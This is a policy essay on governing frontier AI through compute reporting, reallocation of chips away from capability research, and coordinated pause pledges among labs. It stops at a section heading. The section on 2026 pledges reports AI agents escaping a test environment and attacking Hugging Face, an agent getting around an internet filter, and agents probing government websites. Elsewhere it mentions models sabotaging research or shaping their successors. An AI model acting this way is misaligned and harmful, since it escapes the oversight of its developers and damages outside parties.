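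New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The transparency report it requires has the same contents as California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the developer's names, offices, major owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years or when that information changes.

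This resembles a register of companies more than a register of compute. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois uses almost the same words. An agency could try to use this power to ask for chip counts or planned runs without a new law, although developers would probably argue that it covers only the kinds of information listed.

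In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027 and publish a safety framework from January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work.

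The audit is an improvement, but it is narrower than that description suggests. The Illinois General Assembly's text lets auditors see unredacted documents and forbids developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and may require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The auditor must say whether the developer substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, but that section does not require any figure for compute. The developer then publishes a redacted copy and sends the same version to the state, so officials may see less than the auditor did.

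All three states therefore learn about safety practices but not about planned training runs or chip stock. A transparency report may imply that a completed run used more than 10^26 operations, because the law defines frontier models by that threshold, but the developer need not disclose whether the total was just above it or twenty times higher.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois can also charge a company with revenue above $500 million a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a missing or false disclosure statement. In all three laws, the main penalty clause applies only to large developers. The well-funded start-up in the earlier example, with a huge model and no customers, would have to report a critical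 incident but would face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. California and Illinois would let a developer meet some or all of its duties through equivalent federal rules, but Illinois would require those rules to include independent audits.

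### The federal attempt

For a little over a year, the federal government required American companies to report much more about compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing a model above the order's threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired or held a computing cluster above a separate threshold had to report its location and total computing power.

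The order also directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very capable model. Commerce proposed rules to do this in January 2024.

In September 2024 Commerce's export-control agency, BIS, proposed a quarterly schedule for the reports developers already had to make. Companies would have notified BIS if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about security and testing. The notices and answers would have revealed planned runs, completed runs, large clusters and safety practices, and no law in force in December 2026 reveals all four.

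President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had not adopted a final rule by then, so the quarterly reports never began. Ansari argues that the order still showed that governments can administer compute-based reporting and that reporting by cloud providers is feasible. This overstates the evidence on cloud providers, since the customer rules were still only a proposal when Trump revoked the order. A reporting duty that rests on an executive order is also fragile, because the next president can quickly revoke it.

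### What cloud providers could report

Many developers rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out already keep detailed records in order to send bills. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose using those companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, and name four capacities they could offer:

- **Security:** protecting models, weights and data from theft or attack.
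- **Record keeping:** keeping high-level information about who used how much compute.
- **Verification:** checking customers' identities and whether what they report about their training is true.
- **Enforcement:** refusing or limiting compute for a customer that breaks the rules.

Governments already use private companies in this way. Banks identify customers and keep records to prevent money laundering, and airlines check passengers' identities and may have to deny them boarding.

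A cloud provider can see which chips a customer uses, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute used, without reading the customer's code or data. They do not think providers can yet tell what data a model was trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without reading the code or data. Confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while processing it, might one day let customers prove these facts without revealing the rest of their code or data.

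Ansari reports that classifiers using this kind of data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. Even without disguise, if a provider has 1,000 large jobs and 20 are training runs, an error rate of 5% in both directions would miss one run and produce 49 false alarms. These errors matter less at the scale of a frontier model, because very few customers rent 50,000 chips at once and a provider can ask them what they are doing.

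The provider can also count chip-hours without knowing anything about the model. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for warnings when a customer's total reaches set fractions of a threshold. At 40% utilisation, a warning at half of a 10^26-operation threshold would come after about 35 million H100-hours.

### Privacy, trade secrets and competition

One objection is that cloud companies would be spying on their customers for the government. Whether they would be depends mainly on how much they report. A total of chip-hours does not show what an individual asked a chatbot, and a high threshold would exclude almost every customer. But a government could later lower the threshold or ask for more data, so the law should limit the data that providers hand over and how long agencies keep it.

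Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A competitor who knew the size and date of a training run could work out roughly when to expect a new model and how ambitious it is. Confidential filing solves most of this problem, and the states already exempt some sensitive reports from their public records laws, but confidentiality rules don't help if hackers steal the agency's files. A database of every planned frontier run and its location would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, so an agency that can't protect it should collect less.

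A cloud provider may also compete with its customers, as Google does with Anthropic, and could use a duty to monitor them as an excuse to look more closely at their work. A duty to report totals gives the provider little new information, because it already has the billing data. Enforcement is riskier, because a company should not be able to cut off a rival on its own suspicion. A regulator could keep that decision for itself and have the provider carry it out.

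Heim and colleagues also warn that foreign customers, including governments, may avoid American providers, and that developers may move to countries with weaker rules. They want many countries to adopt the scheme together. In the chip shortage of 2026, a developer that wanted to move could not easily have found another 50,000 chips abroad, but moving will become easier if supply catches up with demand.

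### One cluster under each regime

Suppose a developer with revenue above $500 million already sells frontier models in Europe and all three states. In March 2027 it orders 50,000 H100s. On 1 September it approves a plan to use them for a 90-day training run, which starts on 1 February 2028. At 40% utilisation, the run passes 10^25 operations on 6 February and 10^26 on 30 March, and ends at about 1.5 × 10^26. The developer releases the model on 1 August 2028.

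The table also applies the abandoned federal rules as if they were still in place on these dates, and its last row assumes that the developer rents the chips.

| Regime | First report about the new run or model | What the authority would learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | By 15 September 2027 | The model will exceed 10^25 operations, with supporting evidence |
| California and New York | By 1 August 2028 | The model's uses and a summary of its risks |
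| Illinois | By 1 August 2028 | The same, followed by an auditor's view of the developer's compliance |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | During 2027, once the developer plans the run | The planned run and how the developer protects it |
| BIS proposal (never adopted) | Report for the third quarter of 2027 | The planned run, with more detail if BIS asks |
| Reporting by cloud providers (proposed) | When the developer reserves the chips | The customer, the number of chips and the length of the contract |

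The EU date assumes that the developer "knows" it will pass the threshold when it approves the plan. A less cooperative company could claim to be unsure until the model passed it, and notify the Commission as late as 20 February 2028, with the run already under way. The states might learn about the model before its release if the developer used the finished model internally and assessed the risks, since its quarterly report would include a summary of that assessment.

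Neither federal rule would have revealed the cluster itself. Fifty thousand H100s can perform about 9.9 × 10^19 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, 1% below the cluster threshold of 10^20. A developer could have kept the cluster at that size to avoid reporting it and built a second one elsewhere.

Reporting by cloud providers has a similar weakness. If the developer rented 25,000 chips from each of two companies and trained one model across both clusters, each provider would count 54 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. Their reports would show a run above 10^26 operations only if an agency added the two figures together. A developer that owned its data centre would have no outside provider, so Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company supplies to itself.

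### Relying on the developer's own figures

Existing reporting laws mostly depend on developers telling the truth about themselves. The Commission can ask for documents, and Illinois will have auditors, but both rely mostly on what the developer writes. The state laws ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework. They don't clearly cover a false figure for training compute, even though one could keep a model outside the law. The special whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who runs the cluster and knows how long the training lasted may have to rely on more general laws.

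A separate report on the hardware would make it harder for developers to lie. Suppose the developer in the example claims that its run took 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold, while its cloud provider reports 108 million chip-hours. Both figures can be true only if the chips achieved about 23% of their 16-bit peak speed. A badly managed run could be that inefficient, but the low figure would give a regulator a reason to ask questions, which the developer's report alone would not.

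Model safety laws also reveal almost nothing about computing capacity under construction, and BIS's remote-access rule serves a different purpose. In the example, the developer orders its chips in March 2027, but the first notice to any authority under current law comes six months later and concerns the model. To judge whether the United States is holding back, a rival government would still have to rely on satellite photographs, company accounts and estimates like Epoch AI's.

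BIS's 2024 proposal came closest to filling this gap. A new version could require companies to report each quarter how many chips they have installed and on order at each site, and require sellers and cloud providers to file matching reports. It could also count all of a company's clusters together, so that no company gains by stopping a cluster at 50,000 chips. Congress would have to pass the requirement as a statute for it to outlast a change of president. The reports would cost little to prepare, since companies that spend billions on chips already know where those chips are.

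## Moving compute away from capability research

A company that keeps buying chips can still slow its AI development by moving some of them from capability research to serving customers or safety work. This approach appeals to people who like existing AI systems but worry about how quickly new ones arrive, because companies can keep using and building data centres.

Moving compute away from capability research covers much more compute than a limit on training runs. The final training run takes only about 10% of the compute that companies use for research and development, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a 2026 essay by felipecalerof. A limit on the size of training runs would not restrict the other 90%.

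### Four options for slowing development at home

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed four ways for the US government to slow American AI companies. They spent less than a week on the list and call it tentative. They would start with the rules that are easiest to enforce and move later to better ones that are harder to administer.

The easiest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Inspection would be fairly simple, since any large training run would be a violation. But that version of a pause would also stop safety research that needs its own compute, and it would not settle how training should resume. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap.

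A government could instead set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. In one proposed version, a company uses at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety work, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether the safety work was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from it. Any capability advance made there would therefore also go to competitors. The government would track models with a combined benchmark score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the minimums if progress was still too fast. The scheme needs auditors with extensive access inside each company. Another drawback is that foreign labs could read the published results too.

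Another option is to make companies wait before using new models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback in which better models help to build better models, and it would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. The faster models improve, the greater the handicap would be. If the length of software task they can complete doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model handles tasks about 2.4 times shorter than a new one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would make the difference about eightfold. Auditors would need to know which model every internal job was running. The rule would fail if researchers got help from newer models through services meant for customers, and it would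 not limit experiments that people or older models designed. Lifland and colleagues would use either this delay or the minimum shares, not both.

The most ambitious option is to cap the risk a company's work may create, as judged by outside assessors, for example at less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company exactly at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year, so the number needs more thought. Under a cap, companies could go faster when they had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if a government runs it well. However, nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a probability, and an incompetent or malicious government could misuse a standard that depends on judgement.

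It isn't obvious which existing law would let a president impose any of this. President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to demand information, but telling companies what to run on their own chips would go much further.

A company could also break any of these rules on chips that the auditors don't know about. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every plan for slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, therefore needs a trustworthy account of what all of a company's compute is doing.

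### How a company would account for its compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to produce that account. They also belong to the AI Futures Project.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. For a research job, the log also links to the code and data, and to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, the log records which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the output later went into training. It normally includes the transcript too, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one.

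Next, the company converts chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours. It publishes the conversion ratios so that outsiders can check them.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting on algorithms, producing training data, training models, and using models internally for any of these tasks. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as no permitted work can improve capabilities much, which is a demanding condition. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips and newly installed racks.

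The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes around 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would miss all of it only 4% of the time. If the hidden share were 2%, the sample would miss it 55% of the time, but a company that hid that much every two weeks for a year would almost certainly have a disguised project chosen at least once. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

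Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen say the basic version is too weak to prove that a company has slowed down if it is trying to cheat. The company might misclassify work or use compute from elsewhere, and employees might hide things from their own managers. They argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if the company tries to cheat. They base that figure on reasoning about possible attacks, not on a trial. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, or 40% more than it reported.

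Dean and Larsen would begin by putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. They illustrate the result with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% | 1% |
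| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capability uses, in the first two rows, fall from 66% to 20%. Customers get about two and a half times as much compute, so the company would have to find buyers for the extra. In the shortage of 2026 that would probably have been easy. Minimum shares of 70% and 25% add up to 95%, which a company with 7% of its compute idle, as in the table, could not reach, so the rule would have to count only chips in use.

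### The estimate of a year's delay

In a version posted under the same title on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capability uses from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each generation speeds up the next.

They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal, which they published quickly. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as the international agreement in their group's *AI 2040: Plan A*.

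Any such estimate depends on how much research slows when it loses compute, how quickly the company's total compute grows, and how close the explosion was to begin with. It also assumes all the leading companies obey the cap. If one ignored it, the explosion might happen there.

Some independent evidence supports the link between compute and capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. The paper tests part of the theory on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Plotting task length against training compute on logarithmic scales gave a roughly straight line with the same slope for both. But these are small families of older models, and the comparison can't show what happens when a company gives up most of its experiments.

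In that model, AI progress slows when compute grows more slowly. Capping research at a fixed percentage of total compute reduces research compute once, but after that, research compute grows as fast as the total.

### What happens when the stock keeps growing

Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents and uses 66% of them, or 660,000, for capability research. A 20% cap reduces this to 200,000, a cut by a factor of 3.3. If the company's stock grows 2.5 times a year, capability research regains its old absolute amount after:

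log(3.3) ÷ log(2.5) = 1.3 years, or about 16 months

By then the company has 3.3 million H100-equivalents, and 20% of that is 660,000. After two years its capability researchers have 1.25 million, almost twice what they started with, without ever exceeding the cap.

| Growth of the stock per year | Time to regain the old amount under a 20% cap | Under a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 18 months | 23 months |
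| 2.5 times | 16 months | 19 months |
| 3 times | 13 months | 16 months |
| 5 times | 9 months | 11 months |

The 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's estimate of growth in chip sales since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts growth in OpenAI's stock of chips at about 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. A cap would last longer if growth did slow. The AI Futures Project assumes the fivefold rate for 2030 to 2033 in its *Plan A*.

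After 16 months, the company would be using 660,000 H100-equivalents for capability research with the cap, compared with 2.2 million without it. A fixed percentage keeps the company's research compute about 16 months behind where it would otherwise have been, but this delay does not grow.

These figures allow a rough check of Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay. If research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 15% cap sets it back by 19 months. The delay in capabilities should be shorter, because the company keeps the models and algorithms it already has. At the other extreme, suppose algorithms kept improving at their normal speed despite the cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts that speed at about 3.5-fold a year. Compute and algorithms together would then improve almost ninefold a year, and the company would make up the 4.4-fold cut in compute in about eight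 months. A year falls between eight and 19 months, so the estimate is plausible if the companies comply.

A government that wanted to hold capability research at 200,000 H100-equivalents would have to lower the 20% cap to 8% after one year and 3.2% after two. Alternatively, it could set the limit as a fixed amount of compute. A percentage is easier to apply to companies of different sizes, but it lets the largest company do the most capability research and gives every company a reason to buy more chips. Under a 15% cap, each extra million H100-equivalents would let a company use another 150,000 for capability research.

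### The cost to the American lead

If only American companies moved compute away from capability research, they would lose some of their lead over Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that they would probably keep the rest. Because compute has diminishing returns, a company that gives up most of its research compute slows its progress by a smaller percentage than it cuts its compute.

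ChinaTalk relies on the same Institute for Progress estimate as Heffernan, that 16 times as much compute gives a 13-month lead before any copying. If American labs cut their research compute by a factor of 3.3 and Chinese labs changed nothing, a 16-fold advantage would shrink to 4.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the remaining advantage would give a lead of about seven months, and copying would reduce it further.

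In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) also thinks the United States has a large enough lead to slow down, but starts from a compute advantage of about 9 to 1. The same cut would reduce that to 2.7 to 1. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. At 2.7 to 1, three equal American labs would each have slightly less compute than a single pooled Chinese project. The American lead therefore looks large enough for a cap this strict only if China's compute stays divided among companies, or if the cap is short.

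### The compute overhang

Chips that a company buys during a period of restraint remain available when the restraint ends. Critics call this a compute overhang and warn that companies could use the accumulated chips for a sudden jump in capability.

The essay by felipecalerof applies this to a six-month pause on large training runs. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so when it ends, companies can train much larger models for the same money. Progress is then faster than it would have been without the pause. If models become dangerous during this fast period, people have less time to study them, even though they arrive later. A growing overhang also makes the pause harder to enforce, since more companies and countries can afford to break it and would gain more by doing so.

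Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. In *Plan A*, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 while governments hold back software. By that estimate, this growth would shorten a year-long explosion to about two weeks.

A one-year delay would have a smaller but not negligible effect. If the stock grows 2.5 times during that year, the same relationship makes the explosion 1.9 times faster, so one that would have taken twelve months takes a little over six. The world gains a year before the explosion but loses almost six months of the period when the most capable systems exist and researchers can study them. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much useful safety work people can do on weaker models.

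One reply is that companies may not catch up completely. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two possibilities. A developer might return to the curve it would have followed without the pause, or it might resume at its old speed and stay behind for good. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere in between. It suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been a lot weaker, developers needed the intervening years to learn how to use so much compute, and a stockpile of chips would not let them skip that learning.

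This is a reason to restrict experiments as well as training runs. If companies only postpone training, they build up what Lifland calls a software overhang, a collection of better methods that they have not yet used and that spies can steal. For example, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next large pre-training run by at least six weeks, but its chief executive acknowledged that smaller research continued and would make up some of the delay. A cap on all capability research would slow that smaller research too.

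Restraint can also end gradually. Felipecalerof proposes a cap on research compute that rises slowly, with a progressive tax below it and a separate cap on training runs as a backstop. Companies willing to pay more tax could do more research, which relieves some of the pressure but also weakens the restraint over time. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, most of the chips would be serving customers when the cap ended. The company would have to drop paying customers to use those chips for research, and long contracts would slow that down.

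The most direct remedy is to stop adding chips. Forethought leans towards restricting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy expensive ones. It admits that this has drawbacks. A shortage of compute would push developers away from large models that reason in readable text and towards smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. New algorithms also reach secret projects more easily than chips do. A limit on hardware would also give up the main advantage of reallocation, because there would be no extra chips for customers to use.

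The overhang argument is strongest against a short pause with no plan for ending it, and much weaker against a long cap that loosens in steps. It matters less to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion today would almost certainly end in disaster, because a faster one could hardly be worse. For someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10%, the extra speed could do a lot of harm.

### Reallocating only after a warning

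*Should we pace AI self improvement*, by Institute for Progress (IFP) researchers Fist and Khan, also proposes moving compute, but only once AI research has become dangerous. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building scientific tools like AlphaFold, making models safer, or repairing weaknesses in widely used software.

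Nobody has set these thresholds yet. In its full report, IFP asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to draft guidelines with companies and independent evaluators. The guidelines would cover how much human supervision automated research needs, how to divide resources between capability and safety research, and how to move people and chips without ruining the companies. Passing a threshold would only lead the government to consider reallocation. IFP does not think the current automation of AI research justifies reallocation. Even the slowed AI development it envisions might be much faster than today's.

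In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP say they aren't certain the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, partly because governments may regulate badly. Slower progress could postpone new medicines and economic growth. They also find the evidence of acceleration mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggested faster progress since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. But they also worry that a government caught unprepared would do something cruder, such as banning new data centres.

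If automated research turns out to be harmless, IFP's approach will have sacrificed very little, while a 15% cap from January 2027 would have postponed a year's worth of better models without any benefit. But waiting is dangerous because the warning may come too late. In IFP's most worrying scenario, leaps as large as the one Mythos made in hacking skills arrive every week or even every day. A company that had never logged or classified its compute could not verifiably reallocate it that quickly, and even Dean and Larsen's disclosures would come out only every two weeks.

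The accounting therefore has to be in place before a threshold is reached. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, but it opposes requiring this by law. This is the weakest part of its plan, because a company close to a danger threshold has the most reason to withhold those figures. Congress could require audited disclosures now and impose the cap only if a threshold is passed. That would go against IFP's advice on mandates, but it would fit most of IFP's criteria for good policy, since it costs companies little if the danger never appears and takes no compute away from customers.

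## Making commitments with competing firms

A company that delays a training run or moves compute away from capability research loses ground to any competitor that doesn't. It can limit the loss by making its restraint depend on what its competitors do, although in the United States an agreement between competitors to slow down may break the law.

### Pausing alone or together

The simplest commitment is a unilateral pause, in which a company stops or slows its work whatever anyone else does. This requires no negotiation and carries little legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic concedes that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't produce the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

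A company can also pledge to slow down if its competitors do, as in the promise between two states described earlier. But if two companies both make this pledge, each can keep waiting for the other, because neither has promised to move first.

An assurance contract lets companies commit without waiting for their competitors to go first. Each company signs a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed, and then it binds them all. A company can therefore sign early without the risk of being the only one to slow down. Crowdfunding works in much the same way, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

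In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, agree collectively to pause under stated conditions, share an auditor and pause if any participant's model fails, or pause because the law requires it. The collective agreement would be an assurance contract if it took effect only once a minimum group had joined.

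### An example with three firms

Suppose three firms do all frontier development. A has 50% of the compute, B has 30% and C has 20%, and each must decide whether to slow down for a year. The payoffs are invented:

- Every firm gains up to 10 points from reduced danger, in proportion to the share of compute that slows down.
- A firm that slows down loses 2 points in delayed revenue.
- It also loses up to 10 points of business to the firms that carry on, in proportion to their share of compute, and they gain what it loses.

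Slowing down alone would cost A 2 points, B 6 and C 8, so none of them does it. The other combinations give these results:

| Firms that slow down | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 15 | −2 | −2 |
| A and C | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| All three | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every firm should sign an assurance contract that needs all three signatures. If the other two have signed, a firm's signature raises its payoff from 0 to 8. Otherwise the contract never takes effect, so signing doesn't change the firm's payoff.

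The drawback is that any firm can block the contract. If it instead takes effect once the signatories have 70% of the compute, one small firm can't block it, but small firms have a reason to stay out. A should still sign, because the contract can't take effect without A. But if A and C have signed, B gets 13 by staying out and only 8 by joining, and C has a similar incentive if A and B have signed. B and C should therefore each sign only if they expect the other to refuse.

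Suppose A refuses to sign. It might refuse if it thought the danger was exaggerated and valued reducing it at less than the 2 points it would lose by delaying. B and C together have only half the compute, so neither version of the contract takes effect. They lose nothing, but nobody slows down. If B and C delayed anyway, they would lose 2 points each and A would gain 15. With these payoffs, signatories gain only if they have more than 60% of the compute, so a contract with a lower threshold could leave them worse off than no contract.

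By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had 58% of the compute used by the five frontier labs. If the invented 60% threshold were right, those three would need Google DeepMind or Meta to join them to reach it.

### What makes a pledge credible

Competitors will rely on a pledge only if they can tell when it applies and whether the company is keeping it. A credible pledge needs:

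- a trigger defined in advance, such as a model passing a particular hacking test, so that the company can't decide later that the moment hasn't come
- a stated action, such as using no more than 20% of compute for capability research, since nobody can check a promise to be careful
- an outside check by somebody who can see the company's records and doesn't depend on its goodwill
- a cost for breaking the pledge that is larger than the gain
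- a condition for ending it, so that the restraint neither lasts forever nor stops as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

The penalty for breaking a commitment may have to be large. If all three firms in the example have agreed to slow down and A secretly carries on, A gets 15 points instead of 8. To deter this, a fine would have to exceed 7 points if detection were certain, and 14 if A had an even chance of avoiding detection.

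Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the "if-then" commitments that AI companies had been publishing. Many were vague and openly provisional, but he saw them as first attempts that companies could improve with use. Revising commitments this way is sensible for a company learning to manage its own risks, but it works badly between competitors, who have little reason to slow down in return for a promise that the other side can change on its own.

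### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable because the old pledge could have required a unilateral pause, which loses points for every firm in the example. It also shows that a pledge is worth little when only the company that made it enforces it.

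By June, Anthropic was making a conditional offer instead. In the essay that Felstead quotes, it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The condition is fairly clear, but an expectation is weaker than a promise, and no such verification existed. Anthropic acknowledged that no institution yet had the authority and technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

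In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. Critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The request isn't necessarily hypocritical, since each firm in the example wants everyone to slow down but loses by going first. But the statement committed no company to anything. Felstead points out that no lab paused after tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

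OpenAI paused some of its AI development twice in 2026, both times after accidents. In July, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra. In September, it paused most work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that had got around an internet filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI committed to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A competitor could not have planned around either pause, because OpenAI decided what warranted one only after the event and would judge for itself when to resume.

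### Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as banks do with some of their supervisors.
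2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This provided an outside check before the company had promised much for them to verify. According to Holland & Knight, the limits in the second step could apply to training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, but Amodei did not commit Anthropic to any particular limit.

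Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceX replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The head of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg didn't, and according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive works for dangers that customers can see and would suffer themselves, but less well for an attack on a bystander, such as Hugging Face.

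In *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Hsiao (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown that weekend, saying America must stay ahead of China. On 29 September, however, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board oversight committee.

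The Accord does not limit the pace of development and does little to make its own provisions binding. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements for the US government notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" when agreeing to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The outside check is therefore weak, though better than nothing, and companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

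### What followed in November

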